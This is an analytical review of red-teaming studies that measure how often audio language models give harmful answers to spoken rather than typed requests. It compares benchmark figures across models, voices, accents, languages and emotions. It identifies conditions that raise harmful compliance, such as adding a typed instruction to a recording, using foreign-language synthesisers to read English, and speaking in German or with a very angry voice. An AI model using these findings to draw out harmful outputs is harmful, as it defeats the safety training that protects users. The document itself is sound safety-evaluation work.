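Qwen2-Audio can respond to a recording without any text. When Yang and colleagues sent it the spoken questions this way, it gave at least one harmful answer to 25.43% of them, and 10.06% of all its answers were harmful. These results, reported in the appendix, complete the comparison of spoken and typed questions, with and without a text instruction.

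| Qwen2-Audio | Typed question | Spoken question | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, per question | 20.95 | 25.43 | 4.48 |
| With instruction, per question | 28.48 | 56.67 | 28.19 |
| No instruction, per attempt | 6.59 | 10.06 | 3.47 |
| With instruction, per attempt | 10.93 | 28.11 | 17.18 |

Speech on its own adds about 4 points per question, and the instruction on its own adds about 8. Together they add almost 36, about three times the sum of their separate effects. If we put speech before the instruction in the three-step path, the model swap accounts for 12.85 points, speech for 4.48 and the instruction for 31.24. Speech accounted for 28.19 in the earlier order, where the instruction came first.

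The odds of a harmful answer (harmful answers per harmless one) give much the same result as percentage points, in which a change near zero always looks small. Per attempt, speech multiplies the odds by about 1.6 without the instruction and by about 3.2 with it.

The small gap may be due to chance. It amounts to about 16 of 350 questions, and a test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.16. The two appendix figures also correspond to whole numbers (89 questions and 176 of 1,750 answers), as they would if they came from a single run with five attempts per question. They could still be averages over three runs that happen to be whole numbers.

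*Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reports that Qwen2-Audio answered harmfully in 6.17% of attempts when given speech alone. The first study's appendix puts that rate at 10.06%, even though the later paper credits its figures for the unmodified model to that study and the rates with the instruction match. The reason for the mismatch is unclear. If 6.17% is right, Qwen2-Audio would answer bare spoken questions harmfully slightly less often than bare typed ones, for which the rate was 6.59%.

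Poor speech recognition is unlikely to explain the low rate. The developers, Chu and colleagues, report that Qwen2-Audio gets 1.6% of words wrong when it transcribes clear audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, and Google's synthetic voice should be about as easy to transcribe. Stronger evidence is that the model received the same questions in both spoken conditions and, with the instruction, processed them well enough to give harmful answers to more than half.

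One possible reason is that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, trained Qwen2-Audio for two modes of use. In voice chat, people talk to the model, and in audio analysis, they give it a recording to examine. In the examples Qwen published with the release, voice chat input is audio without text, while audio analysis input includes a typed question such as "What does the person say?" Qwen trained both modes together and uses no special prompt to switch between them, so the model has to infer the mode from the input. A typed instruction that mentions "the audio" looks like analysis. The model may then treat the harmful question as material to analyze, whereas in voice chat it would treat the same question as a user's request. This is a guess, as neither the technical report nor the release post describes how the training data for either mode handled harmful requests.

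The instruction's request for detailed steps could also matter, because Llama Guard is more likely to flag an answer that sets out steps than a short conversational reply. That can't be the whole explanation, since adding the same request to the typed question raised compliance by only 8 points. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the synthetic voice read out both the question and the request for steps. If compliance stayed near 57%, the request would be the cause, and if it fell to around 30%, the mixture of speech and text would be. It would also help to know how many of the harmless replies to speech alone were explicit refusals, because Qwen2-Audio may sometimes just chat about the topic.

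The headline figures therefore describe one way of using these models, in which a typed instruction accompanies the recording. An application that uses Qwen2-Audio this way could well see rates like the 57%, and so could any user who can type while uploading a clip. For a voice assistant, where nobody types an instruction, the better figure is 25%, against 21% for the typed question. A company deciding whether to add a microphone to a chatbot would draw very different conclusions from a gap of 4 points than from a gap of 28.

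The appendix instead compares the 25.43% with Qwen-7B-Chat's 8.10% on bare questions, a difference of 17.33 percentage points. Of that difference, 12.85 points already appear when Qwen2-Audio is given the bare question as text, and the remaining 4.48 come from speech.

No such check exists for the other three models. Yang and colleagues note in the later paper that Qwen-Audio does not support speech without text, so nobody can split its 33-point gap in the same way. That gap may or may not depend as much on the instruction. Qwen-Audio is older than Qwen2-Audio, and its harmless answers to spoken questions look much less like refusals, so the two models may not behave alike.

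### Did the Qwen models ever have those refusals?

The phrase "safety drop" implies that the audio models started out as safe as Qwen-7B-Chat and then became less safe. Yang and colleagues make this claim explicitly, describing the backbone as the model before any adaptation to audio and concluding that its safety alignment is "diluted during the multimodal training".

However, the developers name Qwen-7B, not Qwen-7B-Chat, in both technical reports. In its release post, Qwen mentions only "the Qwen language model". Chu and colleagues are most specific about Qwen-Audio, writing that its language model began with "pre-trained weights derived from Qwen-7B". "Pre-trained" normally refers to the stage before a model learns to chat, so they more likely mean the base model, though the wording does not completely rule out the chat model.

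Qwen-Audio's training procedure makes the dilution idea harder to defend. The developers froze the language model during the long first stage, so that stage can't have weakened any refusal behavior stored in its weights. Those weights changed only in the second stage, the instruction tuning that produced Qwen-Audio-Chat, the version Yang's group tested.

If Qwen-Audio-Chat started from the base model, then it and Qwen-7B-Chat were trained separately from the same model, and the 22-point difference between them on typed questions with the instruction mostly reflects what each learned about refusing from its own training examples.

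Qwen-Audio learned some refusal, or at least some way of avoiding harmful answers, since only 7.47% of its answers to bare typed questions were harmful. For the audio part of its 20,000 instruction examples, the developers wrote demonstrations for each task and had GPT-3.5 generate more questions and answers from the recordings' text labels. In the published example, a user asks what a speaker says and then what mood the speaker is in. Any refusals were plausibly among the text-only examples. If so, the model would never have learned to refuse spoken questions, and the problem would be a gap in the training data rather than a loss of refusal.

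Anyone can check fairly easily whether Qwen-Audio started from Qwen-7B or Qwen-7B-Chat by comparing its language weights with the published weights of both. Qwen-Audio was released as it stood after the first stage of training, which kept the language weights frozen, so they should still be those of the starting model. If they match the base model, Qwen-7B, running the 350 questions on it would give the missing baseline. This check would not settle the matter for Qwen2-Audio, because its report does not make clear whether the language model stayed frozen in the first stage.

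All of this affects the comparison between models but not the gap between spoken and typed requests. That gap is 33 points whichever model Qwen-Audio was built from, because it compares Qwen-Audio with itself. The backbone comparison more accurately shows a "safety difference" than a "safety drop", but it is still useful in practice. A company that replaced Qwen-7B-Chat with Qwen-Audio and used the same instruction would see compliance rise from about 22% to 77%.

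### SALMONN and its Vicuna backbones

SALMONN avoids the problem of the wrong starting point because removing the LoRA weights that Tang and colleagues added restores the original Vicuna. Comparing the two models on typed questions is therefore close to a true before-and-after comparison. The part of SALMONN that converts sound is unused when there is no audio, so any difference from Vicuna should come from the LoRA weights or the prompt format.

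The Vicuna backbones refused little even before audio training. With the instruction, Vicuna-7B gave a harmful answer to 80.86% of the questions and Vicuna-13B to 76.38%. Audio training could not have raised either rate by 30 points, because the result would exceed 100%. On typed questions, both SALMONN models have lower rates than their backbones, by 17 and 6 points.

Yang's group warns against reading this as better safety, because many of SALMONN-7B's harmless answers were irrelevant. The group thinks SALMONN-13B scores higher than SALMONN-7B because it is more capable and gives irrelevant answers less often. The two backbones also come from different releases of Vicuna, so the models differ in more than size.

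Per attempt, SALMONN-7B gave harmful answers to 52.06% of spoken questions, while Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 61.68% of typed ones. SALMONN's apparent advantage would disappear if only about 16% of its answers were irrelevant and all of Vicuna's were relevant, because the two models would then comply equally often when they addressed the question. With a larger share of irrelevant answers, SALMONN would comply more often than Vicuna.

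Mishearing is again a poor explanation, since SALMONN gets only 2.1% of words wrong on clear LibriSpeech recordings. A better one is the model's habit of responding as if asked for a transcript, which Tang's group calls task over-fitting and analyses with Bayes' rule. For a recording $X$, an instruction $I$ and a possible answer $Y$, the rule gives

$$P(Y \mid X, I) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)\; P(I \mid Y, X)}{P(I \mid X)}$$

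The denominator is the same for every answer, so the choice between answers depends on how likely each one is given the recording alone, $P(Y \mid X)$, and how well the instruction fits it, $P(I \mid Y, X)$. SALMONN was trained heavily on transcripts and captions, so $P(Y \mid X)$ is higher for short texts that closely follow the recording. An unfamiliar instruction, such as a request for detailed steps, may not outweigh that. The model might then repeat the harmful question, which is an irrelevant but harmless response. Some of this tendency may have remained after the short final training stage and produced the irrelevant answers that Yang's group saw.

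The results for SALMONN-13B fit this account less well. On bare typed questions, it complied slightly less often than Vicuna-13B (45.43% against 48.76%), but 38.86% of its answers were harmful, against 21.26% of Vicuna's. Irrelevant answers can't explain that increase of almost 18 points.

The difference arises because SALMONN-13B tended to respond the same way each time it was asked a question, while Vicuna-13B often gave a harmful answer on one attempt and not on another. Among the questions each model answered harmfully at least once, Vicuna gave a harmful answer on about 44% of attempts and SALMONN on about 86% (the rate per attempt divided by the rate per question). SALMONN's consistency may come from training on tasks like transcription, which usually have one right answer.

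Although Vicuna-13B's developers never gave it safety training, almost four out of five of its answers to bare questions were harmless. For SALMONN-13B, that fell to about three out of five. With the instruction, the difference almost disappears, because Vicuna also gives harmful answers in 62% of attempts. Yang's group emphasises the per-question rates, which don't show the decline on bare questions.

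The effect of speech on SALMONN is small by comparison. The spoken-typed gap is 3.43 points for SALMONN-7B and 5.04 for SALMONN-13B, or about 12 and 18 questions out of 350. Neither gap is statistically significant if we treat the typed and spoken sets as independent samples, though a paired test might give a different result. For SALMONN-7B, adding the instruction to a typed question raises compliance by 31 points, about nine times as much as reading the question aloud.

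## How much does the gap vary between models and between voices?

Yang and colleagues tested only four open models, and most of Qwen2-Audio's gap depended on a typed instruction that came with the recording. For their benchmark, JALMBench (ICLR 2026), Peng and colleagues tested ten open models and two closed ones, and they describe no such instruction for their plain requests.

Most of the benchmark's 245,355 recordings are attacks, and only 4,428 are plain requests. These consist of 246 requests of 3 to 29 words, each in a default voice and in 17 other versions with different voices and languages. The default voice is Google's US English synthesiser on its gender-neutral setting. Six people also recorded every request, but the researchers keep those recordings private.

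The table gives compliance rates in percent with that voice, in order of the spoken-typed gap.

| Model | Typed | Spoken | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 | 58.9 | +49.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6 | 41.5 | +28.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | 9.8 | 13.0 | +3.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio (closed) | 0.8 | 3.3 | +2.5 |
| DiVA | 5.3 | 7.7 | +2.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | 12.6 | 14.6 | +2.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash (closed) | 4.1 | 5.7 | +1.6 |
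| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7 | 19.5 | +0.8 |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.2 | 38.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9 | 7.3 | +0.4 |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 |
| Mean | 17.0 | 21.5 | +4.5 |

### A mean gap that fits none of the models

The mean gap is 4.5 points, but no model has a gap between 3.2 and 28.9 points. The median is about 1.8 points, or 1.4 for the ten open models alone. Without LLaMA-Omni, the mean drops to 0.4 points. VITA-1.0 and Spirit LM have gaps of equal size in opposite directions, which cancel out in the mean.

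Typed compliance rates don't predict the two large gaps. LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni comply with almost the same share of typed requests, 9.6% and 9.8%, but with 58.9% and 13.0% of spoken ones. VITA-1.0 and its successor VITA-1.5 have identical typed rates, but their spoken rates differ by 27 percentage points.

LLaMA-Omni is the most informative case because its backbone is safety-trained. It rarely gives harmful answers to typed requests (measured with a silent clip attached), which suggests that much of the safety training still works for text. When the same requests are spoken, the number of harmful answers rises from about 24 to 145.

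For the eight models in the middle of the table, the gap is between one and eight requests. An exact McNemar test can reach the 5% level only if at least six requests change in the same direction. The gaps for SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio, GLM-4-Voice, Gemini-2.0-Flash and VITA-1.5 are five requests or fewer, so they can't be significant at that level. DiVA and GPT-4o-Audio have gaps of six requests each, which would be significant only if no request changed in the opposite direction.

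The judge also adds some noise. When Peng's group had GPT-4o score 1,080 answers three times with some randomness, its verdict varied on 0.83% of them. At that rate, about two verdicts in 246 would vary.

Still, ten of the twelve gaps are positive. If speech made no difference and the models were independent, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. But the models all received the same requests, so they aren't independent, and this is only weak evidence that speech makes a typical model slightly less safe.

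### Why Spirit LM and SpeechGPT look safer with speech

Peng and colleagues attribute the two negative gaps to poor audio performance, citing the models' low scores on the spoken multiple-choice quiz. If each model complies with the spoken requests it understands as often as with typed ones, Spirit LM would have to understand about 48% of the spoken requests (27.2/56.1) and SpeechGPT about 69%. Those figures are plausible for models with such low quiz scores.

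The quiz isn't enough by itself, because SALMONN, which transcribes clear speech well, scored even lower and has practically no gap.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about SpeechGPT in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They gave it all 520 AdvBench requests, both typed and in a neutral synthetic voice. Harmful answers fell slightly, from 19.0% for typed requests to 17.5% for spoken ones. Caution doesn't explain the drop, because the share of answers containing a refusal phrase also fell, from 91% to 65%. At least 17% of the spoken requests therefore got an answer that was not harmful and contained no refusal phrase, as one would expect from a model that had not understood the request. Counting refusal phrases is a crude measure, though, since at least 10% of the typed answers contained one and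 were still harmful.

The evidence for Spirit LM is less direct. In JALMBench, it complied with at most 2% of spoken requests in Russian, Portuguese, Korean, Japanese and Spanish. Spirit LM is a base model without safety training, so this is probably because it can't follow requests in these languages, not because it recognises harm better in them than in English.

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) calls such answers "safe by accident" and counts them separately from refusals. It tested eight recent models with human recordings and with typed requests accompanied by silence or noise. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 gave the fewest unsafe answers (1.1%) but the most accidentally safe ones (9.9%).

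A negative gap of this kind does not make a model safer. A user who wants a harmful answer from Spirit LM can type the request, and improving the model's speech understanding would probably raise its spoken compliance towards the typed rate. Poor speech understanding also makes the model worse at answering harmless spoken questions.

### GLM-4-Voice has two spoken rates

Peng and colleagues report a spoken rate of 19.5% for GLM-4-Voice in their table of typed and spoken results, but 26.4% in their tables of voices and languages, for what should be the same recordings. The difference is 17 requests, and it changes the gap from 0.8 points to 7.7. The other eleven models have the same rate in all three tables. This discrepancy also explains why the paper gives the average spoken rate as 21.5% in some places and 22.1% in others.

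Repeat runs shouldn't produce both 19.5% and 26.4%, because the models always pick the most probable word. The higher figure looks more plausible. GLM-4-Voice complied with between 24.8% and 32.5% of the requests in every other English voice, so 19.5% would make the default voice an outlier. If 26.4% is correct, GLM-4-Voice has the third-largest positive gap of the twelve models, and the mean gap becomes 5.0 points and the median 2.2. The correction matters more for the paper's account of architecture, because the paper cites the similar rates for typed requests (18.7%) and spoken ones (19.5%) as evidence that refusal carries over well from text to speech in models that use discrete speech tokens.

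### The same requests in other English voices

Peng's group tested whether the default voice was unusual by having Google's synthesiser read the requests in a male and a female US voice, and in British, Indian and Australian accents. Three other synthesisers, F5-TTS, MMS-TTS and SpeechT5, also read them. The human speakers were six PhD students, a man and a woman from each of three groups: Chinese, Indian and white American.

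The average rate across the twelve models stays between 21.5% and 24.5% for each of these voices, but individual models vary more. The table below gives each model's lowest and highest spoken rates, in percent, and the gap each rate would produce. It uses 26.4% as GLM-4-Voice's default rate, and the human figure is an average over all six speakers.

| Model | Default | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points |
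|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9 | 56.5 (MMS-TTS) | 68.0 (Australian) | +46.9 to +58.4 |
| VITA-1.0 | 41.5 | 36.6 (Australian) | 44.3 (female) | +24.0 to +31.7 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 26.4 | 24.8 (F5-TTS, SpeechT5) | 32.5 (Indian) | +6.1 to +13.8 |
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0 | 12.2 (female) | 18.3 (Indian) | +2.4 to +8.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 6.9 (SpeechT5) | 15.4 (male, female) | 0.0 to +8.5 |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6 | 11.8 (Indian) | 16.8 (human) | −0.8 to +4.2 |
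| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.7 | 4.1 (Indian) | 8.1 (SpeechT5) | 0.0 to +4.0 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3 | 3.2 (human) | 4.1 (F5-TTS) | +2.4 to +3.3 |
| DiVA | 7.7 | 7.5 (human) | 8.5 (MMS-TTS) | +2.2 to +3.2 |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.6 | 19.1 (British) | 39.0 (male, F5-TTS) | −19.1 to +0.8 |
| SpeechGPT | 20.7 | 19.5 (MMS-TTS) | 27.2 (Indian) | −10.3 to −2.6 |
| Spirit LM | 27.2 | 26.9 (human) | 40.2 (Australian) | −29.2 to −15.9 |

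The same models have very large gaps whichever voice is used. LLaMA-Omni's gap stays above 46 points and VITA-1.0's never drops below 24. But a gap that is small with one voice can be much larger with another. With the default voice, Qwen2-Audio complies with one more spoken request than typed, but with Google's male or female voice it complies with about 21 more.

The speaker's gender probably doesn't explain that rise. The male and female Google voices give exactly the same rate, while the six human speakers, half of them women, average 7.2%. The three other synthesisers also produce rates close to 7%. Something about the two Google voices seems to raise the rate, but the paper doesn't investigate what.

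*Safety for Whom? (2026)* tests gender and age more carefully. It put 290 questions to AI assistants that also process video from the user's viewpoint, using the synthetic voices of a girl, a boy, two women and a man, with the same wording and video for each voice. The share of unsafe answers differed by at most 3.8 points between voices, which is less than the sampling error for a single voice (about 5 points either way). The study used paired tests and corrected for the number of comparisons, and no difference by age or sex was clearly different from zero. With only two male voices, however, it can't separate the effect of a speaker's sex from that of the particular voice.

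### Accents cancel out in the average

In JALMBench, the average across twelve models is 22.1% with both the British voice and the default. The average stays the same because SALMONN's rate falls by 19.5 points with the British voice, while Spirit LM's rises by 12.6 and SpeechGPT's by 6.1.

SALMONN's fall from 95 requests to 47 is too large to be chance. Its rates with the other synthesisers are all between 37.8% and 39.0%, so not every new voice has a large effect. However, the paper gives no refusal rates by accent. SALMONN may have refused the British voice more often or given more of the irrelevant answers that Yang's group saw. There was also only one British voice, so the cause could be that voice rather than the accent.

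Spirit LM's result is just as puzzling, since its rate rises from 27.2% to about 40% with each of the three accents. Peng's group suggests that accents other than American tend to raise compliance because training data contains too little of them. That could explain why a safety-trained model refuses less often, but Spirit LM's backbone never had safety training, so it had few refusals to lose. By the earlier calculation, it would have to understand about 70% of the accented requests and only 48% of the American ones to produce these rates. Google's accented voices might be clearer to this model.

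*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) compared two ways of producing an accent. Some voices came from a synthesiser trained on accented English from Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria. Others were built for another language, such as Japanese or Arabic, but read English text. The researchers played 400 requests in each accent to five open models and used Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

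The six accents in the first group made little difference. Average compliance was between 2.1% and 3.2%, against 2.0% for American English on a slightly larger set of requests. The voices built for other languages had much more effect. Average compliance was 13.1% with the Korean voice, 18.7% with the Arabic and 19.3% with the Japanese, though only 2.8% with the Chinese. Qwen2-Audio complied with 33.2% of the requests in the Japanese voice and 1.9% in American English. Roh and colleagues report an average of 11.4% for this second group, but the seven accents in their results table average 12.8%.

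A Japanese synthesiser reading English is a poor substitute for a Japanese person speaking English. It has to build English words from the sounds of another language, and the result may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model may recognise enough of the request to answer it but miss the word that would normally trigger a refusal. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how well the models understood these recordings before further editing. The first group is the better guide to how models respond to real speakers with accents.

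Newer models' refusal rates also seem to vary little across ordinary voices. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model variants, including Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Gemini-3-Pro, on two sets of spoken harmful requests. One set used clean, neutral speech, and the other mixed accents, ages, genders and emotions, with background sound in 30% of the clips. In English, no model's refusal rate differed by more than 0.7 percentage points between the two sets. In Chinese, all eight refused slightly less often with the varied voices, and the largest drop was 3.4 points, for Gemini-3-Flash.

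The varied set mixes many kinds of voice, so its average could hide opposite effects, as the British average does. Wang and colleagues also discarded any clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. That removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, so the test leaves out the accented speech that models are most likely to mishear.

### Other languages lower some rates and raise others

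Changing the language has a much larger effect than changing the English voice. Peng's group translated the 246 requests into nine languages and converted them to speech with Google's synthesiser. The average rate for spoken requests was 22.1% in English, 18.9% in Chinese, and between 6.5% and 13.3% in the other eight languages.

By contrast, Qwen2-Audio's compliance rate rose from 7.3% in English to 20.3% in German and Japanese, 25.2% in Korean and 27.2% in Portuguese. VITA-1.5 complied with 14.6% of requests in English, 31.7% in Chinese and 25.2% in Spanish, but no more than 5.3% in any other language. The researchers had speakers of Chinese, German, Korean, Japanese and Russian check samples of the translations into those languages. They report no such check for Portuguese, where Qwen2-Audio's rate is highest.

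We can't calculate a spoken-typed gap from these figures because the researchers did not test typed requests in the nine languages. A model might comply more often in Portuguese just because it learned to refuse mainly in English during text training. Roh and colleagues translated all 520 AdvBench requests into five languages and gave each version to their five models both typed and spoken, which controls for this. The table compares their average rates, in percent, with the spoken averages from JALMBench.

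| Language | Peng and colleagues, spoken | Roh and colleagues, typed | Roh and colleagues, spoken | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| French | 13.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 | +1.3 |
| Spanish | 11.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 | +2.3 |
| German | 12.2 | 3.9 | 12.3 | +8.4 |
| Italian | not tested | 4.1 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| Portuguese | 11.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 | +0.2 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded rates.)

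Much of the effect of language also appears in text. Qwen2-Audio's spoken rate is 7.8 points higher in Portuguese than in English, but its typed rate is also 6.2 points higher, so its gap only grows from 1.0 to 2.6 points. In German, however, the average typed rate is only 1.5 points higher than in English, while the spoken rate is 10.3 points higher. MERaLiON, a model developed in Singapore, complied with 4.4% of typed German requests and 20.7% of spoken ones.

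The two studies seem to disagree, since other languages lower the average rate in JALMBench and raise it in the study by Roh's group. The choice of models probably explains this. Roh's group deliberately picked models that refuse most spoken requests in English. Four models in JALMBench also do this, with spoken English rates below 10%: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini-2.0-Flash. All four have a higher average rate across the nine other languages than in English, while the remaining eight models all have a lower one.

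Changing the language can make a request harder for a model to understand, which reduces harmful answers, but it can also weaken the model's refusals, which increases them. A model that seldom refuses in English has few refusals to lose, so the loss of understanding has the larger effect. A model that usually refuses can lose more refusals. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a harmful-answer rate near zero can't fall much. But the models Roh and colleagues tested gave more harmful answers in German than in English, even though they answered only 63% of simple spoken questions correctly in German, compared with 90% in English.

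Savoldi and colleagues found a similar rise with human speakers. Unsafe answers made up 5.1% of the total in English and 10.0% in French, Italian, Spanish and German. However, about three quarters of their test items had the harmful content in typed form, and 31% concerned stereotypes rather than dangerous or criminal acts. The rise is therefore mostly further evidence that models refuse less often in languages other than English, whether the request is spoken or typed.

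### No single emotion is the most dangerous

Feng and colleagues also varied the speaker's emotion while keeping the wording and the speaker fixed. A synthesiser read each of the 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and in angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices at three levels of intensity. At least three people had to agree on each clip's emotion and intensity before it entered the set of 8,320. Each clip came with a typed prompt asking the model to respond to the speech, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

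For five of the ten models, including Qwen2-Audio, the compliance rate varied by at most about two points across the six voices. The other five varied more. The table gives their rates in percent, with each emotion averaged over its three intensities.

| Model | Typed | Neutral voice | Lowest with emotion | Highest with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-7B | 23.7 | 34.2 | 21.7 (fearful) | 32.2 (happy) |
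| SALMONN-13B | 48.5 | 72.9 | 70.8 (angry) | 81.0 (disgusted) |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.2 | 64.0 | 67.5 (fearful) | 71.8 (angry) |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0 | 17.5 | 12.8 (angry) | 16.4 (sad) |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 (sad) | 8.0 (angry) |

An angry voice draws the highest rate of harmful answers from Typhoon-audio and MiniCPM-o-2.6 but the lowest from SALMONN-13B and SpeechGPT. SALMONN-7B and SpeechGPT give more harmful answers to the neutral voice than to any emotional one. For SALMONN-7B, the gap is 10.6 points with a neutral voice but slightly negative with a fearful or angry one.

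SALMONN-7B gave fewer harmful answers to the angry voice than to the neutral one, but it also used refusal phrases less often, in 9% of answers compared with 17%. Harmful answers apparently fell because the model lost track of the request more often.

Feng and colleagues have little evidence for their conclusion that moderately strong emotion is often riskier than mild or intense emotion. For each model, they compared three intensities of the most harmful emotion, excluding the neutral voice. Medium intensity gave the highest rate of harmful responses in five of the ten models. In one of those five, DeSTA2.5-Audio, the medium and low levels differed by only one request in 520. For SALMONN-13B, medium-intensity disgust was the safest, at 72.3%, compared with 88.1% for mild and 82.7% for intense disgust.

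The clearest effect of emotional intensity is in MiniCPM-o-2.6, which complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in a mildly angry voice, 3.7% in a moderately angry voice and 16.9% in a very angry voice. The gap between its compliance with spoken and typed requests is about 2 percentage points for a neutral voice and almost 16 for a very angry one.

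## Do other studies and newer models show the same gap?

LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 had the two largest gaps in JALMBench, and a separate team found that they also lost the most refusals when requests were spoken instead of typed. That team's paper, *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026), compared voice assistants on general knowledge, instruction-following and safety. For safety, the team gave each model the 520 AdvBench requests, both typed and read aloud by Google's synthesiser. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a set phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

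The table gives refusal rates in percent. The last two rows are cascades, with Whisper as the speech recogniser.

| System | Typed | Spoken | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.5 | 11.3 | −87.1 |
| VITA-1.0 | 95.2 | 26.7 | −68.5 |
| Mini-Omni | 86.3 | 37.1 | −49.2 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 92.9 | 57.5 | −35.4 |
| DiVA | 99.2 | 98.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7 | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| Whisper + Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.5 | 98.1 | +1.5 |
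| Whisper + GPT-4o | 98.3 | 98.3 | 0.0 |

An answer without a refusal phrase may not be harmful, so these drops probably overstate the rise in compliance. LLaMA-Omni used no refusal phrase for 88.7% of the spoken requests, while in JALMBench it gave harmful answers to 58.9%. The two benchmarks use different requests, but some of the difference must come from answers that neither refuse nor help. VITA-1.0 got 83% of typed multiple-choice science questions right but 29% of spoken ones, so it probably misunderstood many of the spoken harmful requests too. Chen and colleagues checked their other automatic scores against human raters, but not the score based on refusal phrases.

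Still, the pattern closely matches JALMBench. In both benchmarks, the gap between spoken and typed requests is large for LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 and very small for DiVA and Qwen2-Audio. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both teams used Google's synthesiser and JALMBench took some of its requests from AdvBench.

The first cascade is a useful control for LLaMA-Omni because it uses the same speech encoder and text model. The text model refused 98.1% of the spoken requests when given transcripts. LLaMA-Omni, which instead passes the encoder's features through an adapter, refused 11.3%. A poor encoder or an unsafe text model therefore can't explain LLaMA-Omni's low refusal rate. LLaMA-Omni's refusal rate on typed requests also supports the JALMBench evidence that the text model's safety training still works for text.

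The same refusal rates appeared in the preprint, *VoiceBench* (2024), so the large drops all come from models released by October of that year.

### Newer models tested in both forms

Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of typed and spoken requests in newer models. Their benchmark, VoxSafeBench, has 8,708 items on explicit harm in English and Chinese, covering 20 kinds of harm. They adapted the requests from existing text benchmarks, reworded any that would be awkward to say aloud, and used the same wording for the typed and spoken versions. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, counting one as a refusal if it declined or deflected without giving any usable harmful content. This definition includes more than explicit refusals, so the answers not counted as refusals are at most those that complied plus some incoherent ones.

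The table gives these refusal rates in percent. The spoken requests were in clean, neutral speech. "Thinking" marks a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | English, typed | English, spoken | Chinese, typed | Chinese, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 96.3 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.4 |
| MiMo-Audio, thinking | 94.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 | 98.1 |
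| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (closed) | 89.3 | 92.2 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro (closed) | 82.5 | 92.1 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o-Audio (closed) | no result | 97.0 | no result | 97.2 |

For the open models, the rates for typed and spoken requests differ by at most 1.6 points, and speech is safer about as often as text. The largest difference is for Gemini-3-Pro, which refuses 9.6 points more often when the English requests are spoken. With varied voices and background sounds, the biggest fall in refusals compared with typed requests is 4.4 points, for Gemini-3-Flash in Chinese. GPT-4o-Audio has no typed result to compare with its spoken one, so its figures can't show whether speech makes a difference.

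This is good evidence that speech makes little difference for these models. However, Wang's group checked DeepSeek-V3 against human raters on other tasks in the benchmark, but not on explicit harm. The benchmark also leaves out poorly transcribed clips, so it can't show what happens when a model only partly understands a request.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether each request was unsafe. Kimi-Audio answered yes for 77.4% of the typed English requests and 58.5% of the spoken ones, although its refusal rate fell by less than a percentage point. MiMo-Audio answered yes for 12.3% of the typed requests and 81.0% of the spoken ones, again with almost no change in its refusal rate. A model's answer to this question therefore doesn't seem to reliably predict whether it will refuse.

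### Fewer refusal phrases without much more harm

In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) mainly studied attacks on omni-models, which handle text, sound and images in a single network. As a baseline, they gave five of these models 100 plain requests from JailbreakBench, both typed and in synthetic speech. They recorded how often an answer contained no refusal phrase, and scored each answer with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how specifically and convincingly the answer complies.

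| Model | No refusal phrase, typed | No refusal phrase, spoken | Harm score, typed | Harm score, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 8% | 26% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 2% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5% | 20% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| InteractiveOmni | 26% | 38% | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o-audio (closed) | 10% | 27% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 10% | 26% | 0.04 | 0.05 |

All five models used refusal phrases less often when the requests were spoken, by 12 to 18 points. The harm score barely moved. Most of the extra answers without a refusal phrase must have been close to harmless, perhaps because the models declined in other words or talked about the topic in general terms. A study that only counted phrases would have reported a gap of 16 points here. (The harm score is an average, so 0.05 could mean five fully harmful answers in 100 or ten that are half as bad.)

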